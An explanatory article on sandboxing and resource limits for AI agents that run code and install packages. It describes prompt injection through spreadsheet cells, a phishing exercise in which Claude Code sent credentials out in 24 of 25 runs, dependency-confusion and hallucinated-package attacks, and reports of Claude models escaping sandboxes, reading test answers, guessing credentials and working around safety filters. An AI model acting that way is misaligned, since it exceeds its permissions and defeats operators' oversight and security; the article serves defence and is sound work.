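# Sandboxing and resource limits for AI agents that run code and install packages

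## What does a model control when it gets a Python environment that persists?

A code interpreter is a tool that lets a language model write and run a program, often only a few lines of Python, and read the printed output as text. Language models make mistakes in long calculations and cannot take in a very large spreadsheet at once, but a short program can do the calculation or process the spreadsheet. Since 2023, the large AI companies have built such tools into their chatbots and sold them to developers. Many AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps and choose their own tools) now get a Linux workspace with a command line, a disk and the ability to install more software.

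Usually no human reviews this code before it runs. The model writes it during the task, often after reading files or web pages from strangers. An attacker can plant text in those files or pages that the model takes as instructions (prompt injection). Operators therefore run the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change and connect to, and how much of the machine's resources it can use.

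### One request, step by step

Take a public chart service. Anyone can upload a spreadsheet, ask in ordinary words for a chart, and get a picture back. One user uploads `sales.xlsx`, a year of orders, and asks for revenue by month. The operator's server copies the file into the sandbox and sends the model the request, the file's name and a description of the code interpreter. The model replies with a program:

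```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_excel("sales.xlsx")
chart = sales.groupby("month")["revenue"].sum().plot.bar()
chart.figure.savefig("chart.png")
```

*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), which describes OpenAI's service for developers, stresses that the model can only propose a command, not execute it. A server forwards the command to the sandbox, collects the output and adds it to the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the model answers without proposing another command. The model also sets a cap on the output of each command. If the output exceeds the cap, the server keeps the beginning and the end and cuts the middle, so that ten thousand printed rows do not crowd out the conversation.

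In the chart service, the server passes the text to the interpreter process, the running Python program that holds the session's variables. A process is a running program together with its memory. The interpreter process can add up revenue within its own memory, but to reach the disk, the network or another process it must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Loading `sales.xlsx` takes one call to open the file and more to read it, and saving the chart takes calls to create a file and write to it. The kernel checks these calls against the permissions of the user account that runs the process. A program can ordinarily affect the rest of the machine only through system calls, so the kernel limits what the model can do outside the process, however its Python is written.

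Which kernel that is depends on the sandbox. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and processes, but it shares a kernel with the other containers on the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on hardware that the host imitates in software. According to AWS's *Session management*, each session of Amazon's code interpreter gets a dedicated microVM, a small virtual machine with few virtual devices, made to start fast. Product terms don't reliably reflect this difference. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the developer documentation for that tool, uses "container" to mean a fully sandboxed virtual machine.

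The chart program fails on its first run because the table library pandas needs a second library, openpyxl, to read Excel files, and this sandbox lacks it. Python prints an error naming openpyxl, the server returns the error to the model, and the model proposes a new command, `pip install openpyxl`. A package is software bundled for installation, and a package registry is a public store of packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Python's installer, pip, finds openpyxl in PyPI, downloads it and any packages it depends on, and writes them to the sandbox's disk. The model sends its program again, and this time the program creates `chart.png`.

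Ten minutes later the user asks for the northern region only. The model needs to write only a line or two of code, because the table `sales` is still in the interpreter's memory and openpyxl is still on disk. This is a persistent session, which means that variables, files, installed packages and processes survive from one call to the next.

Servers rarely hold a model's commands for a human to approve. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, shell commands from the company's hosted agents run without approval unless the developer changes the setting. Without an approval step, the model can use the commands it writes to do anything the interpreter process's account is allowed to do: read and write files, start programs, contact network addresses, and use as much processor time and memory as the sandbox allows. Providers restrict these abilities in different ways. OpenAI's hosted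 shell, for instance, runs commands without administrator rights but lets them start services inside the container.

### What arbitrary code, persistence and installation add

A calculator tool takes an expression and returns a number, so its operator can specify in advance everything it will do. Similarly, if the chart service gave the model only a fixed function that draws bars from two columns, a misled model could do little more than draw a wrong chart.

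A model that can run arbitrary code is not limited to that list. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a plain container with Python, a few scientific libraries and internet access, and set them non-programming tasks. Asked for three sentences of exactly equal length with no word in common, one model wrote a script that counted characters and looked for overlaps. Another, given industry reports of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), searched them with ordinary command-line tools and then wrote its own extraction program. Neither the script nor the extraction program came with the sandbox. The same freedom lets a program written to draw a chart open any other file the account can read, or loop until something stops it.

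Persistence lets the model work in small steps and build on earlier results. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes versions that preserve different amounts. In the August 2025 version, Claude writes a Python file and runs it with a shell command. The file survives if the next request reuses the container, but the variables are lost when the command ends. The January 2026 version can also keep the state of the Python interpreter. For the chart service, keeping variables means the model doesn't have to reload the spreadsheet for every follow-up question. Persistence also carries over whatever one program leaves behind to the next, such as an altered file or a process still running in the background, so the operator needs a policy for when to reset the environment.

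When a model can install packages, the model rather than the operator chooses the software. In a chemistry task, one of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. It installed a chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict. The model then switched to a different program, which converts chemical names into structures, and installed it along with a Java runtime that no operator had foreseen it would need. Operators also no longer have to prepare an environment for each kind of task. Cheng and colleagues used a single shared image (the template from which containers start) of about 1.1 GB, whereas task-specific images for software-engineering agents can take up to 6 TB across thousands of tasks.

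The sandbox's effect on answers varies by model and task. Cheng and colleagues compared seven models with and without it in six domains. With the sandbox, GPT-5's score rose from 87.8 to 97.9 in mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 59.3 to 72.0 in instruction following. But GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine, and the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, lost 13.5 in mathematics. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may well make better use of a computer. The experiment also enabled code execution, file access and package installation together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without installation.

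### From ChatGPT Code Interpreter to ChatGPT containers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Code Interpreter in 2023 and for a time called it Advanced Data Analysis. The tool accepted only Python, but a Python program could run shell commands through a standard module. OpenAI also gave developers a version in its Assistants API, which it has since deprecated. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter* gives the API's shutdown date as 26 August 2026. Anthropic's tool for developers also began with only Python, then moved to Bash commands and file operations in August 2025.

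ChatGPT followed within months. The software developer Willison tested it in January 2026 and found that it now ran Bash commands directly (*ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, 2026). It also ran programs in JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++, on both free and paid accounts. Willison could find no official documentation of the change, so this account rests on one outsider's experiments, and partly on what ChatGPT reported when told to explore its own environment.

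Code in these containers could not make outbound network requests, yet `pip install` and `npm install` both worked. Settings inside the container pointed the installers to an internal OpenAI address instead of the public registries. This kind of server, called a package mirror, fetches packages from a registry, keeps copies and serves them to sandboxes. Mirrors let sandboxes install packages without open internet access, though they have weaknesses of their own. When Willison asked for a fun package from npm, ChatGPT chose one, and the installer reported adding 41 packages in two seconds. The settings also listed mirror addresses for Rust packages and Docker images, but the container could use neither at the time.

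A separate tool could download a file from the web into the container. When Willison had ChatGPT assemble an address, the tool refused it because it had not appeared earlier in the conversation. This restriction makes it harder for a hijacked model to leak data by putting it in a web address. Willison thought the restriction was sound but wondered whether a skilled attacker could get around it.

### Current settings compared

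OpenAI offers developers a hosted shell for the same kind of work. Xu and colleagues contrast it with Code Interpreter, which runs only Python. The large providers now also rent out agent platforms, which give the model a fuller workspace for longer jobs. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* and setup guide give the figures below for its platform. Google's *Code execution* describes its simpler tool, and its *Environments in managed agents* describes its agent platform. Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents* gives that platform's network default. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the limits for Amazon's AgentCore, and its *Resource management* describes the network modes. Serverless, a maker of deployment software, documents which mode permits package downloads.

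The settings are from late 2026, except ChatGPT's, which are from the time of Willison's tests. A dash means that these sources give no value for the setting.

| Environment | Languages | Installing packages | Outbound network | Memory | Session lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, tested by Willison | Python, Bash, JavaScript and nine others | pip and npm, through a mirror | None for code; separate download tool | – | – |
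| OpenAI API, Code Interpreter | Python | – | None by default | 1 GB; 4, 16 or 64 GB on request | Expires after 20 idle minutes |
| OpenAI API, hosted shell | Python, JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby, Go | Yes, once the developer allows the registry | None by default; allowlist | Set per container | Set per container |
| OpenAI Agents API (beta) | Python, JavaScript, shell | Python, npm and system packages | Open by default | 1, 4 or 16 GB | Deletable after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals |
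| Anthropic, code execution tool | Python, Bash | No | None | 5 GiB | 30 days from creation |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents (beta) | Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust, Java, Ruby, PHP, C, C++ | pip, npm, apt and others | Open by default if created through the API | Up to 8 GB | – |
| Google, Gemini API code execution | Python | No | – | – | 30 seconds per run |
| Google, Gemini managed agents (preview) | Python, among others | Yes | Open by default | – | Reusable by ID, with files and packages |
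| AWS, AgentCore Code Interpreter | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | Yes, in Public mode | Default mode reaches Amazon's storage service, not the public internet | 8 GB | 15 minutes; up to 8 hours |

The network column matters most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leave the network open by default on their agent platforms, while the older OpenAI and Anthropic tools keep it closed by default. If an operator moves the chart service from Anthropic's code execution tool to its Managed Agents through the API and keeps the default settings, the same model can reach almost any address on the internet. Anthropic recommends limited networking with a list of permitted hosts instead of this default, unless the agent must reach sites that nobody can name in advance.

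The lifetimes measure different things. When an OpenAI container expires, its files and Python objects cannot be recovered. Anthropic's tool saves an idle container after about five minutes and can restore it within the 30 days, but it starts a new one for each request unless the developer passes back the old container's ID. The 30 seconds in Google's row is the time limit for a single run of code.

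The simplest of these tools may be enough for the chart service. Anthropic and Google both preinstall pandas, openpyxl and the charting library Matplotlib, so the library the model went to the registry for would already have been installed. An operator who starts with a similar set of libraries can turn off package installation and accept that a few unusual requests will fail.

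## How can untrusted text end up as running code?

If an operator turns off package installation, the interpreter still runs every program the model sends it. A harmful program can come from a user who asks for one, a stranger who hides instructions in a file or web page, the author of a malicious package, or the model itself, which may make a mistake or go too far in trying to complete its task.

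### Four sources of harmful code

The chart service is open to the public, so a malicious user can directly ask it for a program that searches for other customers' files or floods someone else's website with requests.

Without ever using the service, an attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent reads while working for an honest user. A hostile package already contains the harmful code when the agent downloads it, so the model writes none of that code.

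Harm can also occur without an attacker. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), weaker models are more likely to misread a situation, while stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a more serious case, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests of their hacking skill and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

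Training can accidentally encourage this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports that some training environments rewarded the model for guessing credentials. The behaviour then spread to other environments, and Anthropic left the environments that had rewarded it out of later training runs.

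Newer Claude models reach outside their sandbox less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to state that it suspected a test, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

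### From a spreadsheet cell to a Python program

Suppose `sales.xlsx` has a column of delivery notes that the shop's customers typed. One customer has typed a few sentences addressed to an AI system, claiming that the task requires an extra step. The user who uploads the file has never read that row.

Pandas loads those sentences as a string of characters and doesn't execute them. The risk begins when the model writes a program that prints the first rows so it can see what the columns contain. Its next input holds the operator's instructions, the user's request and the customer's sentences in a single sequence of tokens. Markers show which part came from a tool, and developers train models to give such text less authority. But the model learned this preference from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

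Usually the model ignores the planted sentences and draws the chart. If it follows them, its next program contains the extra step, perhaps a few lines that read files unrelated to the chart. The server forwards this program like any other, and the planted step runs with the same account permissions as the chart code. The user may still receive a correct chart and notice nothing.

Web applications face an older form of this problem, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Developers reliably prevent this by sending the text separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, since they process data and instructions in the same way. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) called prompt injection a fundamental and unsolved weakness of all language models. An operator can reduce the exposure by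 showing the model only column names and data types, but an attacker can put instructions in a column name too, and many questions require the model to read the cells.

Anthropic received a report of a working attack of this kind on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account.

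### Why a model's refusal is not a boundary

Models refuse many harmful requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1, working as a coding agent, 61 requests that broke the company's usage policy, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time, and it helped with 98.4% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests. Claude Opus 5 refused the malicious requests less often (83.6%) and helped with the permitted ones slightly more often (99.7%). The test did not include the extra filters that Anthropic may add in its products. Even with these refusal rates, a user can repeat a refused request, and the model may comply on a later attempt.

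Results from other test sets do not combine into one figure. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code requests, including the CIRCLE benchmark, and found that they use the same headline number for different measurements. They also cite their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models, which bears directly on code interpreters. The models refused nearly all requests for harmful information in prose but were more willing to write the matching harmful program, with a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024), an early test suite that covered code interpreter abuse, is now only of historical interest.

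A higher refusal rate would still not make refusal a security boundary, because whether a model refuses depends on its input, and the attacker writes part of that input. In contrast, if the interpreter's account has no permission to read a file, the kernel rejects any attempt by that account to open it, whatever the attacker has told the model.

Refusal also depends on something looking wrong. A program that reads a file and sends it to a server may be making a backup or stealing data, depending on who owns the file and the server. The model often lacks that information.

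In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which runs on a developer's own machine. The email looked like ordinary collaboration. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt contained instructions for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

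The model offered almost no protection against this email. All 24 successes came from the same well-made prompt, though, so they don't show how often such emails would work in general. Anthropic's defences in the model check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. As Anthropic pointed out, a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. Only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, either a network rule that blocks the transfer or a file restriction that keeps the credentials out of reach.

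After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat for discussion. Somebody then pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, so the team added a distinctive marker to the thread to help it notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### How small failure rates add up

Injected instructions rarely succeed on the first try against a strong model. According to Anthropic's May 2026 figures for a benchmark of such attacks run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. When they could make 100 attempts and adapt each one to the results so far, they succeeded in 5–6% of cases.

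If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.1% per attempt, this gives 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. One person with a script could send a public chart service a thousand hostile uploads in a day, although repeated attempts also make detection more likely.

Treating attempts as independent gives only a rough estimate of the risk. An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts, so the real risk can be higher. It can also be lower, because a model may be easy to hijack in a few situations and very hard to hijack in the rest, and a hundred attempts in a hard situation achieve little. In the extreme case, a model that always fails in one situation out of a thousand and never in the others has an average failure rate of 0.1%, and repeating an attack in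 the same situation doesn't raise that rate.

The late-2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for the Claude 5 models come from the September 2026 system card. Gray Swan changed its attacks between tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the models against each other.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
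|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% after 10; 6.5% after 15 | 5.8%; 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10; 4.8% after 15 | 3.9%; 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% after 10; 1.0% after 15 | 0.7%; 1.0% |

Measured success was mostly lower than predicted, so on these tests the differences between targets had a larger effect than what attackers learned. Measured and predicted success agree for Fable 5.1, but its rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The 63% is an extrapolation because none of these tests went to 1,000 attempts.

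The rates also depend heavily on the attacks used. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and begun testing the model together with its surrounding filters.

Coding agents fare worse against a stronger attacker. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then turned on probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The success rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Real attackers could seldom practise on their exact target, and Anthropic treats the result as a stress test.

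All the successful attacks without probes were against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic's service switches to when a filter detects a possible cybersecurity risk. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, meant to prevent misuse, had passed requests to a model that was easier to hijack. An operator who relies on a model's published resistance to attacks should therefore check which model answers when a filter intervenes.

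Most of these numbers concern Claude because Anthropic publishes them. VentureBeat compared three developers in early 2026 and found that only one published success rates by number of attempts. Other developers' models do worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. The best of them in September was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding them, but its result fits the rest of the evidence. An operator should expect some planted instruction to succeed eventually.

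### Asking a human first

An alternative is to have a human approve each step. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required it to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, but Anthropic worried that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

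The company then put the agent's commands in an operating-system sandbox, which lets them read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default. The agent rarely has to ask permission within these limits, so prompts fell by 84%.

Approval therefore works best with a sandbox. Ideally, an expert gets only occasional requests, each about a consequence they can judge, such as whether a certain file may go to a certain address. Many Claude Code users come close to this because they are developers who can read shell commands. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they watch its general direction rather than each step. Such oversight becomes harder as commands grow longer and several agents work at once. Expertise also helps little when the expert trusts the wrong source,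 as in the phishing exercise, where the employee had no reason to reject a step that seemed to come from a colleague.

Asking users to approve code does little to secure the chart service, because many may not read Python. Approval can protect a user from instructions in a file, but it can't protect the operator or other customers from a malicious user, who would approve the attack. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Cowork, whose users are mostly not programmers, and relied on a virtual machine with fixed limits.

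An approval prompt protects only against what happens after it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file that defined a command. Claude Code ran the command at start-up, without any decision by the model and before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has answered.

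A second model can take over approving commands. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default, uses a classifier to judge each command. The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic presents it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. The agent may also get around the check. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally, Mythos 5.1 tried to finish the user's task by working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or by starting other agents with those checks disabled.

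### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even if some planted instructions get through, an operator can limit what they achieve. Willison, the developer who tested ChatGPT's containers, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination of conditions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a lightweight Linux sandbox, defines it as a single context that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the model and the external communication to send the private data out, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

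In the chart service, the uploaded spreadsheet supplies two parts of the trifecta: the revenue figures are private data, and the delivery notes are untrusted content. No setting can separate them, because the model needs the file, so the only part left to restrict is external communication. Without outbound network access, a planted cell can still spoil the chart, but the code it leads the model to write has no direct way to send the figures to the customer who planted it. On an agent platform with an open network, the same upload would bring all three parts together.

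Meta turned this idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under the Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, for instance by a human who approves its actions. The last property is broader than in Willison's version because it also covers an agent that deletes or alters data without sending any of it out.

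Meta gives examples of each pairing. A travel assistant reads web pages and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before it books anything and may visit only addresses that come from trusted sources. A research assistant can read and send requests to any website, so it works in a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent that can change internal systems sees only material from authors the company has vetted. An agent may also switch pairings during a session. For example, it may browse first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal data.

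The rule's main strength is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But it needs interpretation when applied to code interpreters, because every program that saves a file changes state. Read literally, the rule would count the chart service as having all three properties even without network access. The rule becomes usable if only changes outside the sandbox count, but it then depends on the sandbox containing the code.

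Two properties can also be enough for harm. An agent that reads untrusted pages and can use the network freely can attack other people's systems or send spam without access to private data. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", but Meta warns in its text that the rule is not enough to protect against spam, the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

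The rule also fails to cover the attack in the phishing exercise, where the malicious prompt came through an employee. An operator would normally count an employee's prompt as trusted input, so an internal coding agent that accepts prompts only from employees would comply with the rule and still be exposed to this attack.

Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a human supervises it, but supervision has the same weaknesses as human approval. Evoke Security (2025), a security firm, objected that it shifts the burden to the user, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Wang and Zheng argue that a legitimate step often needs the whole trifecta, so confining a single process cannot break it. They propose splitting the task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access.

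## What can a package do when the agent installs it?

When the chart service's model ran `pip install openpyxl`, it chose only the package's name. Strangers wrote the code that was installed in the sandbox, and neither the model nor the operator read it. Package code runs with the same permissions as the programs the model writes, so an attacker whose package the model installs doesn't also need to hijack the model's reasoning.

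### From a name to running code

pip starts by asking PyPI which versions of openpyxl exist. Unless the command specifies a version, pip picks the newest one that works with the installed Python, reads which other packages that version requires, and does the same for each of them. openpyxl requires only one. JavaScript packages tend to bring in far more. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite an earlier finding that anyone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

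pip then downloads an archive of each package. If the archive is a source distribution, pip has to build the package by running a build script, traditionally called `setup.py`. The package's author writes this script in ordinary Python, so it can do anything that the account running pip can do. Even a command that only downloads a source distribution may run part of the script, because pip uses it to find out what the package requires.

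If the archive is a wheel, the author has already built the package, so pip copies the files to disk without running a build script or any other code from the package. The package's code can still run when Python next starts or when a program imports it.

Each time Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in the folder where pip installs packages. These files mainly list other folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes every line that begins with `import` (Warsaw, 2026, *PEP 829*). A wheel can contain a `.pth` file, whose code then runs the next time Python starts, even if no program uses the package. In the chart service, the interpreter was already running when the model installed openpyxl, so it would not have read a new `.pth` file. The next `pip install` would have read it, because pip is a Python program.

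Importing a package also runs its code, and the import may not appear in the code the model writes. For example, when a program reads an Excel file with pandas, pandas imports openpyxl. The imported code runs in the interpreter process and shares its memory, including the `sales` table if one of the user's earlier requests loaded it.

Python's Steering Council has accepted Warsaw's proposal to restrict how packages run code at startup, according to the developers' discussion of *PEP 829*. Under the proposal, Python will stop executing lines in `.pth` files after a three-year transition, and packages will instead name their startup functions in a separate type of file that is easier to audit. Warsaw concedes that a hostile package will still be able to run code at startup. The existing `-S` option turns off this startup mechanism, but Python then can't find installed packages without extra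 configuration.

npm packages can contain lifecycle scripts, commands that npm runs before, during or after an installation. For years npm ran them automatically for every package. Since July 2026, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12 has run them only if the project allows it. The new version also refuses packages that come straight from a Git repository unless the project permits them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gives the reason: settings inside such a package could replace the Git program that npm calls, and so run code even with scripts turned off. The rival installer pnpm had disabled dependency scripts eighteen months earlier, by the blogger Robert's dating.

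These defaults help less when an agent does the installing. npm stores the approvals in `package.json`, a project file that a coding agent can usually edit, so a misled agent can approve a script itself. The defaults also don't stop a package from running code when it is imported. In September 2026, Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm seized npm and PyPI at once"), reported malware that ran when somebody used the code normally, rather than during installation.

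### How a hostile package gets chosen

An attacker can publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one and wait for somebody to mistype the popular name. Models rarely mistype names, but they copy them from documentation that an attacker may have edited. To test this, Bagmar and Saraf wrote small Python projects, altered the setup instructions so that following them would install something harmful, and asked each coding agent to install whatever the project needed. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the output. An attack counted as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing, because a later warning can't undo what the code has already done.

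Every pairing caught obvious misspellings, such as "tranformers" for "transformers", in at least 29 of 30 runs. The table shows how seven of the pairings did on harder attacks.

| Harness and model | Hyphen missing from name | Second registry overrides a public package | Unknown external registry | Version with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
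| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 2 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |

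The agents were much better at spotting suspicious package names than suspicious sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because models have read many security advisories about misspelled packages, whereas instructions to use an additional registry are routine in company projects and seldom malicious. Detection also depended on the harness. When the unknown registry had a local address, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all 10 runs through Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 through Copilot CLI, with identical project files. Newer models may do better, but an operator who moves a model to a different harness can't assume it will catch the same attacks.

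The second-registry attack works because pip takes the highest version number it finds in any registry it searches. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry and tell pip to search it alongside PyPI. In the test, the added registry supplied an internal package that the project needed and a hostile copy of pytest, a common testing tool, numbered 99.0.0. The attack also works in the other direction, when an outsider publishes a package on PyPI under the name of a company's internal package, with a higher version number. In 2021 the security researcher Birsan used such packages to run code inside Apple, Microsoft and other companies. An operator with a package mirror should therefore make it the sandbox's only registry instead of having pip search it alongside PyPI.

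#### Names that models invent

A model sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered that name in advance, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early test in which the researcher Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It drew 30,000 downloads in three months, though automated copying of the registry may explain some of them.

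*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025) was the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. They worked out which packages each sample needed, partly by asking the model that wrote it, and compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% named a package that did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

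An attacker benefits from an invented package name only if it recurs. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package references were invented, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024, and DeepSeek was no longer an outlier. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several providers.

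Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. Within about six months, someone had registered packages under 25 of 2,282 invented names, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time. The study found no effect on registrations, but it could have detected only a large one. The models also suggested 23 other names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

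None of the five models is a current flagship, and Churilov tested single answers rather than agents. An agent that asks for a nonexistent package gets an error and usually tries another name, so an invented name does harm only if someone has already registered it. In a small check by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models worked out the right package name from a project's code in every run.

Checking whether a package name exists doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker has already registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names that small local models produced already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

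An attacker can also tell the model which package name to use. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes malicious skills that steer a model towards a chosen package. Skills are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In the chart service, the customer's delivery note could recommend a library for reading that kind of spreadsheet. A model that would refuse to send files to a stranger may still install the library, because installing one is an ordinary step. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which strong defences stopped every attack that used explicit instructions, but the same harmful code got through in 11.6–33.5% of cases when it was hidden in documentation that the agent reused.

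### When a real package turns hostile

Checking the name and the registry doesn't help when an attacker takes over a real project. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, confirms that a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages in September 2025. Its code searched each machine for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, then sent them to the attacker. With a stolen npm token, the worm could publish infected versions of the victim's packages. It also posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, and each new installation exposed more of them.

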